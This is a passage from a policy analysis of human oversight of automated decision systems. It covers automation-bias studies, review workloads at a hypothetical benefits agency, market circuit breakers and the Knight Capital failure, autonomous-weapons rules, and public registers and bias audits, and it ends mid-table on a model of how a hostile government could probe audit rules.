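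In the first two studies, with 1,509 members of the public, 11.1% followed the algorithm's score and 10.5% followed the consultants', a difference that chance could easily explain. In the third study, with 1,345 civil servants, 4.8% followed the algorithm and 8.6% followed the consultants, so officials gave the algorithm less weight than they gave human experts.

This result doesn't show that reviewers in a busy office would catch errors. Participants saw the evidence against the score on the same screen, in plain words, while a caseworker may have to look for it. They also had no experience of the algorithm being right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this is why their results differ from those in aviation and healthcare, where people have learned to trust reliable equipment. They expect that officials could become more deferential as they get used to AI. The civil servants had also just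 lived through the childcare benefits scandal. Those who did not know that public bodies used algorithms showed no significant distrust of them.

The second study also found what the researchers call selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. When the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, 12.3% of participants let her go, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. Whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants made no significant difference. Civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. The researchers think the scandal had made these officials alert to discrimination, though some may have given the answer that looked best in a survey linked to the government.

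American judges have shown a similar bias in real cases. Kentucky required judges to consult risk scores when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. Research that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite found that judges were more likely to override low scores for Black defendants than similar scores for white defendants, so their independent judgment made the outcome less fair.

Reviewers may also see a bias and go along with it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between job or loan applicants (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Some received advice from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They followed it as often as others followed an AI that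 ignored those characteristics. They may have done so knowingly, since participants earned more if the people they chose did well. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Much of the disagreement between experiments probably comes from who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In those four, experts did tasks from their own field. Five of the studies that found bias used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by working fast. Three that tested experts on realistic tasks also found it, but their evidence was much weaker. These are only a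 few studies, and experts in a busy office can also have reasons to hurry. Still, an experiment with online workers is weak evidence about an experienced caseworker who has time to read the file.

### Where reviewers improve on the machine

The Los Angeles researchers built an AI assistant that checks each legal requirement and quotes the passage in the court file that supports its answer. They had 66 law students review real cases, some with the assistant and some without. Students who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that students without it got right.

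Most of the gain came from the software. Students alone were right 78% of the time about whether the creditor had sued before the deadline, compared with 87% for the assistant alone and 88% for students with the assistant. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but these differences could be due to chance. The trial does show that a reviewer can use a good tool without simply obeying it. The students could check a recommendation by reading one highlighted sentence, which is much easier than searching some 55 pages.

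The best evidence that officials contribute judgment of their own comes from an American child-protection agency. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial covering 4,681 decisions on whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. For a random selection of families, teams of about five social workers could see an algorithm's score from 1 to 20, similar to the one used in Allegheny County. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

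The teams' notes suggest that, with the family's history already summarised, they paid more attention to information the software didn't have, such as a recent change at home. The result did not come from following the score, and the teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm alone would have done worse than workers who could consult it. They had to estimate this because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide alone.

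The social workers had information that the algorithm lacked, whereas the online workers checking emissions had only the table they were shown. A caseworker at the benefits agency who can telephone an employer is more like the social workers.

### Twenty reviewers and 4,000 claims

Suppose the agency employs twenty reviewers who can each spend six hours a day reviewing. Together they have 7,200 minutes, or 1.8 minutes for each of the day's 4,000 claims. If they review only 600 claims, they have 12 minutes for each.

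The software makes 80 errors a day. A random sample of 600 claims would contain 12 of them, and reviewers who catch half the errors they see would catch six. If the agency could instead choose 600 claims that contain 60% of the errors, the same reviewers would see 48 and catch 24 in the same hours.

Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. The table assumes that they overturn 1% of the correct decisions they see, and that reviewers with only 1.8 minutes catch 30% of errors instead of 50%.

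| What the agency reviews | Minutes per claim | Errors seen | Errors stopped | Correct decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 claims | 1.8 | 80 | 24 | 39 |
| 600 random claims | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 600 selected claims | 12 | 48 | 24 | 6 |

On these assumptions, reviewing every decision does more harm than good if both kinds of mistake count equally. It stops as many errors as selective review but creates 39 new ones. An agency that adopted full review could still truthfully say that a human checks every decision.

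Even with selective review, reviewers who never missed an error would stop only 48, because the other 32 would be in claims that nobody opened. In the more realistic case, 56 wrong decisions still go out every day. Better selection would put more of the errors in front of reviewers, and better working conditions would help them catch more of the errors they see.

### Designs that help

Reviewers can reduce anchoring by forming their own view before they see the software's answer. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied on AI more when they saw its recommendation first, and made more accurate decisions when they consulted it afterwards. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the public changed their answers more often. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment did not test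 this. The paper also cites research in which the designs that best reduced automation bias got people to verify the output independently.

Assessing claims independently takes longer. If each claim takes twenty minutes, the twenty reviewers can handle 360 a day instead of 600. The agency should probably reserve independent assessment for claims where the reviewer must judge, for example, whether a late form was dishonest. For facts that a reviewer can check at a glance, the Los Angeles results support showing the answer with its source.

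None of these experiments compared selective review with random review, so the case for selective review rests mainly on the arithmetic. The child-protection trial offers some support, since the gains were concentrated in complex referrals, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty. But an agency that relies on its software to pick out uncertain cases will miss errors in the cases the software rates as certain, such as misread four-weekly payslips.

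The agency could guard against this by choosing 500 claims and drawing the other 100 at random. On a normal day, the random claims would contain about two errors, and reviewers would catch one. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 10%, they would contain about ten, and reviewers would catch five. One such day could be chance, but two or three in a row would be a good reason to stop the software.

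The agency also needs to know whether its reviewers catch half the errors they see. It can find out by adding invented claims with known errors to the queue, while making sure that none leads to a real payment or refusal. One test per reviewer per day would take about 3% of their time and give 100 results in a five-day week, enough to distinguish a 50% catch rate from a 30% one. The tests must include misapplied rules as well as typing errors, or the agency will overestimate its reviewers. They must also continue after training, because reliance can grow with use. Spatola recommends testing whether users still detect failures after repeated exposure. Such tests measure how alert reviewers are, but there is little direct evidence yet that they also make reviewers more alert.

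Agencies often already have data on how frequently reviewers overrule the software, but the figure is easy to misread. In the Los Angeles audit, the court had granted all 92 default judgments in a random sample of requests, including six it should have rejected outright. The lack of refusals was a warning there, but an office with excellent software could also have none. A high override rate isn't necessarily better, since judges in several American jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which Green counts as a harm. An agency therefore has to check whether a sample of overrides was right and compare override rates for different groups of claimants.

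Some evidence suggests that protected time helps reviewers catch mistakes. Law students who worked without the AI assistant and had up to ten minutes per case rejected eight of the 11 seriously defective cases they saw, while the court's staff had let such cases through. The students also had a checklist and fresh training, so time was not the only difference. In the emissions experiment, slower workers were more accurate after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, but they also raised more false alarms. More time helps most when a reviewer can use it to get more information, for example by calling an employer.

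Someone also has to compare the reviewers' corrections. Five reviewers might each fix one misread payslip on the same day without knowing about the others, and the software would misread more payslips of the same kind that night. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend a further layer of oversight above the people who check individual outputs, in which staff look for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned. At the benefits agency, these staff would also need the authority to stop the software before the next batch of letters goes out.

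## Limits for decisions too fast to approve one by one

The benefits agency sends its letters in nightly batches, so staff who notice a misread payslip have until evening to stop the software. A trading program can send thousands of orders while its supervisor reaches for a phone. Nobody can approve those orders one at a time, so people have to set the program's limits before it starts.

When people cannot approve each decision, they can set in advance what the system may do, how much of it, where or to whom, for how long, and under what conditions it must stop. A fraud program, for example, might be allowed to hold new claims but not to cut existing payments. It might be limited to 200 holds a day, in one region, until the end of March, and be required to stop if the share of held claims doubles. This form of over-the-loop control requires people to decide beforehand how much damage they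 would accept from a system that nobody is watching.

Financial markets have used such limits since the 1980s, and their regulators have described the failures in unusual detail.

### The flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within minutes. Staff of the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash. Their reports, collected in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, focus on a large fund that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The fund's algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

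High-speed traders bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. That raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion. By 2:45:28 p.m. buyers were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of what they had offered to buy that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

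The fund had limited how fast its algorithm could sell, but had tied that limit to a quantity that the algorithm's own selling helped increase.

The cause of the crash is still contested. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to US charges over large orders he had placed intending to cancel them, and prosecutors said these orders had contributed to the crash. Whatever the cause, no official could have assessed the market and called a halt in the time available, but the exchange had chosen the conditions for the pause in advance.

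### Halts and price bands

American exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index had fallen 22.6% in a day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges with advisers from large trading firms, explains the current version. Before the market opens, a central data processor calculates three levels, at 7%, 13% and 20% below the S&P 500's previous close. From 9:30 a.m. it checks the index every second. If the index reaches the 7% level, the processor alerts the exchanges, which stop trading in every share for 15 minutes. Auctions then match the waiting orders and trading resumes. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. From 3:25 p.m. only the 20% level applies.

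The exchanges needed several attempts to find these levels. They first set them in points, so as the Dow rose, a smaller percentage drop was enough to halt trading. In October 1997 a 4.5% drop halted trading, and a second halt at about 7% ended the day. Regulators thought this far too sensitive. The exchanges raised the first level to 10%, but the flash crash fell just short of it, and in 2012 they lowered it to 7%. A benefits agency that capped refusals at a fixed number would have the same problem as its caseload grew.

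One share collapsing on a calm day doesn't trigger a market-wide halt, so exchanges also use price bands. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's share with a recent average price of $25. Exchanges allow trades only within 5% of that average, between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell drops to the bottom of the band, or the highest bid rises to the top, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel that order. Otherwise trading in the share stops for five minutes. In 2025 prices reached the 15-second stage 97,195 times, and only 10,763 pauses followed. This stage lets exchanges set tight bands without stopping trading every time a price reaches the edge of one.

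Price bands don't stop slow declines, because each band follows the average price over the last five minutes. A share that fell half a percent every minute would lose about a quarter of its value in an hour without touching its band.

### Knight Capital

Other controls operate within a single firm. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have pre-trade limits designed to block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed a preset amount of capital, or if they look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition of earlier orders. A kill switch cancels a program's waiting orders and blocks new ones, either automatically at a preset loss or when somebody presses it.

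Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of American share trading, lacked adequate versions of both on the program that sent its orders to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure on August 1, 2012. A technician had installed new code on only seven of the program's eight servers, and no colleague checked the work. On the eighth server, the setting for the new feature activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Programmers had since moved the counter that tracked when a customer's order was complete, so the old function kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades and left Knight with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. Knight lost more than $460 million.

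Knight had parts of a working safeguard. From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not act on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. At the morning's average pace, the program would have passed that limit in under a second. Senior staff watched the position grow on a screen that showed no limits, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians then tried to repair the program while it was running by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function there too.

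Knight's compliance staff had earlier concluded that its controls satisfied the market access rule. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, but had not considered what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026), a conceptual essay, argues that rules fixed in advance fail once systems act faster than their overseers can respond, because a rule written in 2024 cannot anticipate what an AI agent will decide in 2026. Knight's $2 million limit is a partial answer. Had it been connected, it would have stopped the orders even though whoever chose it had not foreseen the forgotten code. But the essay is right about harm that stays within the limits. For example, a daily cap of 200 refusals would not stop software that wrongly refuses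 100 people every day.

### The rush before a halt

A limit can also change how people behave as it gets closer. Traders who fear that a halt will leave them stuck with falling shares may sell early, and so trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, China introduced a market-wide halt with a 5% trigger in January 2016. It tripped on two of its first four days, and China soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price adjustment and failed to steady the market.

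*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a trading halt. In the model, investors pay less for shares they may soon be unable to sell, so prices swing more as the market nears the trigger. Consistent with this, volatility and trading volume both rose near the trigger in E-mini futures trades from 2013 to 2020. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a few shares that hit their price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew six-fold as the market index came within 3% of a market-wide halt.

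In the United States, by contrast, the S&P 500 fell 7% and triggered a trading halt on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that prices were less volatile after trading resumed, and it saw no sign that prices were drawn toward the triggers. The index fell as much as 6.07% on March 11 without reaching the 7% trigger, and as much as 12.18% on March 16 without reaching the next one at 13%. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

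Both bodies represent the people who run the halts, and four halts in ten days are not much evidence. Chen told Vereckey that the market would probably have been fine without them. His futures data also have a weakness, since a market close to the trigger has already fallen a long way and may be volatile for that reason alone. The two sides agree more than it appears, because Chen advises setting the trigger well outside a market's normal movements. The S&P 500 had fallen 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962, whereas China set a tighter limit on a more volatile market.

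### Weapons and cyber defence

Armed forces set similar limits for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further instructions. Senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack are exempt from the reviews.

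The operators of these defensive systems can intervene but may not have time to. A missile that appears 27 kilometres from a ship and flies at 900 metres per second will arrive in 30 seconds. If the interceptor needs ten of those seconds, an officer has 20 seconds to notice the alert, rule out a false radar track and decide. If six missiles arrive together, the officer has about three seconds for each. The officer is on the loop throughout, but the captain already made the important decision by switching the system to automatic.

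Cyber defence is just as fast, but many of its actions are easier to undo. Rozenshtein reports that the federal cybersecurity agency's autonomous systems block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year, or about 32 a second. A wrongly blocked connection is usually a nuisance that someone can reverse. The counterattack he imagines happens at a similar speed, but it cripples a foreign military and might start a war. A government could let software block connections by itself and still have people decide whether to attack other countries' networks, accepting that those decisions will sometimes come late.

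Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, without agreeing on a treaty. The convention's expert group works by consensus, so one government can block a text. Its mandate was to report to a review conference in November 2026 on the elements of a possible agreement, and governments would still have to negotiate the agreement itself. In the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, 166 countries voted in December 2024 for further talks, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

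After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks recorded this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). According to China's vaguer account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Neither account makes clear whether an officer who has three seconds to consider each missile counts as involved. Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower and clearer commitment when they met in 2024, recorded in writing by the White House, to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

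### Limits for a benefits office

The benefits agency seldom has to act within seconds, so it can use wider safety margins than a ship or a stock exchange. Its faulty payslip update caused 25,600 extra wrong decisions because it ran for 80 working days. An automatic pause after five days would have cut the number to 1,600 (4,000 × 0.08 × 5). A staged rollout, in which the new version first handled only 5% of claims, would have cut the number much further.

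| How the agency runs the faulty update | Extra wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| On all claims for 80 days | 25,600 |
| On all claims for 5 days | 1,600 |
| On 5% of claims for 5 days | 80 |

A staged rollout also needs someone to compare the results. Knight installed its new code over several days, but the orders it was written to handle did not arrive until August 1, so the early stages tested very little. The agency could run the old and new versions on the same 200 claims a day and have staff read every case where the results differ. About 16 of those cases a day would involve four-weekly payslips, and someone would probably notice the pattern within a day or two.

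The agency can base an automatic pause on the number of refusals, since it cannot count errors it has not yet found. Suppose it normally refuses 800 of its 4,000 daily claims. If claims are independent, chance alone will rarely move that figure by more than 75. If all the misread payslips led to refusals, the count would jump to 1,120, and a trigger at 1,000 would stop the software on the first night. But a fault that wrongly refused 160 people and wrongly paid another 160 would leave the count unchanged, so staff would have to catch it through random checks. The trigger should compare refusals with a fixed baseline as well as with last week's average. Otherwise it will miss a slow rise, just as a price band misses a slow fall in a share's price.

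Daily caps guard against deliberate misuse as well as faults. If the software could stop at most 200 existing payments a day, a minister's order to stop 40,000 would take 200 working days. Robodebt went from about 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 notices a week, so an annual cap of twice the old number would have been reached in two weeks. But the ministers who wanted the scheme would presumably have set a higher cap, so a cap restrains a minister only if someone else has to agree to raise it.

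Some acts should be delayed even when nothing looks wrong. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) describes computer systems that engineers deliberately slowed to protect some other value. For example, the stock exchange IEX passes incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre. This delays them by 350 millionths of a second, which ordinary investors don't notice but which stops the fastest traders from exploiting prices that the exchange has not yet updated. A waiting period before the agency takes a debt from someone's wages would similarly do the agency little harm while giving the person time to find a payslip. But the period must start only once the person has seen the notice. In Michigan, some people's time to appeal ran out before they knew of the accusation.

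The agency must also decide what happens to payments during a pause. If it stops them all, a family may miss a rent payment and be unable to undo that later. Continuing existing payments is easier to reverse in principle, because the agency can ask for the money back, but claimants who have already spent it would face a new debt. Continuing to pay is therefore a safe default only if the agency absorbs the cost of its own mistakes when claimants have been honest.

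### What limits cost

Any trigger will sometimes stop software that is working properly, for example when a factory closes and hundreds of its workers file claims that the rules don't cover. If six false alarms a year each held all claims for one day, 24,000 claims a year would be a day late. The five-day pause prevents 24,000 wrong decisions each time a fault like the payslip error occurs. Even if that happened only once in ten years, there would be ten one-day delays for each wrong decision avoided, which seems worthwhile. The agency could reduce the delays by holding only refusals and letting payments through. Six false alarms would then delay about 4,800 decisions if refusals stayed at their normal level, and more if they had jumped.

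A fixed cap on payments can do more damage in a recession, when claims may double within weeks, because it would keep people waiting when they most need money. The agency should therefore cap refusals and debt notices but let payments rise with demand.

Limits can also put whoever adopts them at a disadvantage against rivals who don't. Stock exchanges avoid this by halting trading together, though the timing is imperfect. In March 2020 the Chicago futures exchange halted trading by hand after hearing on a conference call that the stock exchanges had stopped. It was about a minute behind them each time, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps. Navies have no such arrangement, and one that waits for human approval may lose a ship to an enemy that doesn't. Rozenshtein expects officials to cite competition with China as a reason to avoid delays in Congress. That argument has some force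 for missile defence but none for a benefits agency, because no rival gains an advantage if the agency takes longer to decide the warehouse worker's claim.

Emergencies are the usual reason for lifting a limit, and the limit can stay lifted after the emergency ends. Rozenshtein counted more than 40 continuing national emergencies in the United States in 2025. He worries that surveillance set up during a two-day AI-enabled attack would stay in place afterwards in case of another. He suggests, among other measures, that Congress make emergency declarations expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, though he notes that a president could veto such a law.

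The benefits agency could apply the same idea to its software. If a manager lifted the cap on debt notices after finding a large fraud ring, the software would restore the cap after 30 days unless someone other than the manager approved an extension. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have renewed some for decades.

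## What audits and records reveal, and what they give away

A cap on debt notices restrains the benefits agency only if somebody can check whether the software stayed within it. An audit is a systematic check of a system's design, records or results by its operator or an outsider. Governments use several kinds of audit, and each detects some faults and misses others.

| Instrument | What it could reveal at the benefits agency | What it would probably miss |
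|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment before use | A plan to average annual income, as Robodebt did | A fault in a later update |
| Public register | That the agency scores claimants for fraud, and from what data | Wrong decisions |
| Decision log | Who raised the cap on debt notices, and when | Whether the rule itself is lawful |
| Statistical test of outcomes | A jump in refusals | A fault that affects only a small group |
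| Independent inspection | Warnings that managers ignored | Whatever happens between inspections |

### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into operation, publish the results, and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever they change what the system does. New systems have had to comply since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, and amendments in 2023 and 2025 added bias testing and strengthened monitoring.

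The assessment is an online questionnaire with weighted questions about the system's design, algorithm, data, type of decision and impact. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that the answers add up to a score that places the project on a level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact). Projects at level 2 or above need a peer review.

An assessment at this stage can stop a bad policy before it harms anyone. If the benefits agency had to describe how it would calculate income, a peer reviewer could ask whether an annual average satisfies a law based on fortnights. But the department answers the questions about its project itself. The officials behind Robodebt left averaging out of the cabinet proposal, and they could have left it out of a questionnaire too. Outsiders may notice such gaps if the assessments are published, but the law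 professor Teresa Scassa observes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that only some are on the government's open data portal.

### Registers

A public register lists the systems an administration uses. Canada published its first federal one in November 2025, as an early version for consultation. Officials assembled it from existing documents, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and replies to access-to-information requests. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the federal government's more than 200 organisations. About a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used.

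One entry describes a tool that finds employment insurance cases where a recalculation would change nothing. A claimant might want to know how often the tool is wrong and who checks it. Das and colleagues found that entries seldom explained how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures, and that many mentioned no uncertainty. Scassa suggests that entries also state whether a person oversees the system and whether it has generated complaints, and link to its published assessments. The Treasury Board Secretariat has until the end of 2026 to publish a second version, and in June it reported "substantial progress", according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

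Britain and the Netherlands have more usable registers. Britain's gives a standard set of facts about each tool. The Dutch register covers national and municipal bodies, has a public search page, and lists the specific data a system relies on. Its 13 police entries include facial recognition and predictive policing. If the Dutch tax authority had entered its childcare benefit model in such a register, outsiders could have seen years earlier that the model used nationality.

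New York City publishes an annual list of its algorithmic tools, and the 2026 edition was the longest so far. But the state comptroller, who audits the city, found that the city still lacked a complete inventory because it relied on agencies to report what they used. As of April 2026, the city had only partly carried out recommendations the comptroller made in 2023, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Some risk assessments remained voluntary. The city was due to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June. By August, it had budgeted for six staff but announced little else.

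### Logs

A decision log records what the software did in each case. For the warehouse worker's claim, a useful log would contain the wage data as it stood that night, the software version, the score, the threshold, the rule applied, the name of anyone who changed the result, and how long the reviewer had the file open.

With simple rule-based software, an auditor might do without some of these records by running the claim again, but this is unreliable with AI models. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had the AI model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, then repeated the task five times with the same settings. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.78% of the questions. If the agency's results varied at the same rate, about 111 of a day's 4,000 results would change on a second run, so the agency must store the original output. It must also protect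 that output from loss. Yorke lost the raw outputs of an earlier experiment when someone deleted the cloud environment that held them.

Logs can also expose systems that nobody registered. For *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the Auditor General of Ontario, an independent inspector, used the province's network monitoring to see which AI websites civil servants visited between April and August 2025. The one approved chatbot made up 6% of their use of popular AI chat sites, so a register of approved tools would have missed the other 94%.

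### What a sample of 400 can find

The benefits agency already gives its reviewers 100 randomly chosen claims a day, so an auditor could collect 400 in four days. If the software gets 2% of claims wrong, the sample should contain about eight errors. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points either way. The auditor would usually estimate an error rate between 0.6% and 3.4%. A faulty update that raised the true rate to 10% would produce about 40 errors, which nobody could mistake for bad luck. Halving the margin would take 1,600 cases.

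Suppose foster carers make up 0.5% of claimants, or 5,000 a year, and the software wrongly refuses 40% of them because it counts their allowance as wages. That is 2,000 wrong decisions a year, but it raises the overall error rate only from 2% to about 2.2%. A sample of 400 contains two foster carers on average. Such a sample would include no wrongly refused carers 45% of the time, and an auditor who did find one would probably group it with the other eight errors.

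If the auditor instead drew 200 cases from foster carers alone, about 80 would be wrong. Knowing which group to sample is difficult, but appeals and complaints can point to one. The auditor could also compare refusal rates for every group in the database, but among 100 groups, about five would look unusual by chance.

All of this assumes that the auditor checks claims against the law, and not only against the software's specification, which Robodebt's averaging followed.

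An accuracy figure can also hide differences between versions of a model and the effect of leaving cases out. Yorke set up the model in eight reasonable ways, with different instructions and examples. Each setup agreed with human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of the questions, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the setup. An agency could therefore switch to an equally accurate version and change the answers for many people while its audit figures stayed the same. The share would probably be lower for benefits, because approving or refusing a claim leaves less room for disagreement than sorting questions into 21 topics. When Yorke counted only the questions on which all eight setups agreed, one setup's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although its answers had not changed. An auditor therefore needs to know which cases an agency left out when it calculated its error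 rate.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a statistical test but leaves most of the choices to the organisation being tested. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

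The audit compares how different groups fare. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with that law, though other discrimination laws still apply.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for these audits and found 116. Some used artificial "test data" instead of real applicants, which the law allows when an employer has too little data of its own. One auditor had generated scores with a random number function. Employers may also pool their data, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2%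 of the data. At the benefits agency, that rule would let an auditor leave out the foster carers and any other group of up to 20,000 claimants.

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. Suppose another 25 people in the example above applied without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall to 40 ÷ 125, and the ratio to 0.64. If the tool advanced them all instead, the ratio would be 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. Under the milder assumption that these applicants resemble the known ones, the share falls to 28%.

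Many employers publish nothing, and outsiders can't tell whether they are breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and employers decide for themselves whether they meet that description. A missing audit may therefore be a violation or may mean that the employer judged its tool exempt, the problem that gives *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, its title. As with the UK's rules on automated decisions, an employer can avoid the duty by giving human judgment a larger role, at least on paper.

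Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports the state comptroller's findings on the DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17. The staff also called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their test calls never reached the department. Employers can be fined up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but that deters few of them if complaints don't reach the department. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

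### Who pays the auditor, and what the auditor can see

Under Local Law 144 the employer hires the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to keep the employer happy. Gerchick and colleagues noticed one auditor that graded tools as having "passed" various standards even when demographic data was missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which it failed a tool. This doesn't prove the auditor was lenient, since an employer whose tool failed could drop the tool and publish nothing. Requiring auditors to send every report to the regulator would settle the question. Auditors also told researchers they struggled to get the data they needed, so even an honest auditor may end up testing whatever the client supplies.

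A public inspector doesn't depend on clients for business and can usually demand internal documents. Ontario's Auditor General examined a facial recognition service that residents will have to use to register for online government services. The vendor had supplied a test report, but the inspectors found that the test sample was too small and did not represent the province's population. The ministry had not addressed this, although Ontario's AI directive requires representative test data. A register entry could have truthfully said that the vendor had tested the system without mentioning these problems.

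The inspectors also looked at software that writes medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Of the 20 vendors the province had approved, 11 had submitted no outside audit report or security certification, and five had not submitted the required risk and privacy assessments. The government's own files showed that evaluators had noticed mistakes, including invented information, in the notes from most of the approved products during procurement, but only an outsider acted on this evidence.

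Public inspectors come late, however, and can usually only recommend changes. New York's comptroller published the findings on Local Law 144 almost two and a half years after enforcement began. A benefits agency whose faulty update harms 320 people a day also needs its own checks.

### What a later government can learn

These audits failed because they revealed too little. Peterson, who described the "score-to-action layer" between an AI model's output and an official decision, considers a risk of fixing that. If governments adopted clear tests and kept good records, a later, hostile government could learn from them which abuses its own system would let through.

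A minister might want to hold up claims from an opposition town. If the agency has good records and tests every rule change, a proposal to add a postcode to the fraud score would fail at once. The minister's staff might then propose extra checks on tenants in older flats or, if the system flags that, on people with seasonal employers. They learn more about what passes from each result, and eventually they find a neutral-looking rule that mostly affects the town. Nixon's chief of staff was looking for the same kind of cover when he suggested pulling Republicans' tax files along with Democrats'.

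Peterson calls the boundary between what passes and what the system flags the "alignment surface", and models the chance that a hostile successor finds a way through it:

p = 1 − exp(−(μ0 + ηxs))

| Symbol | Meaning |
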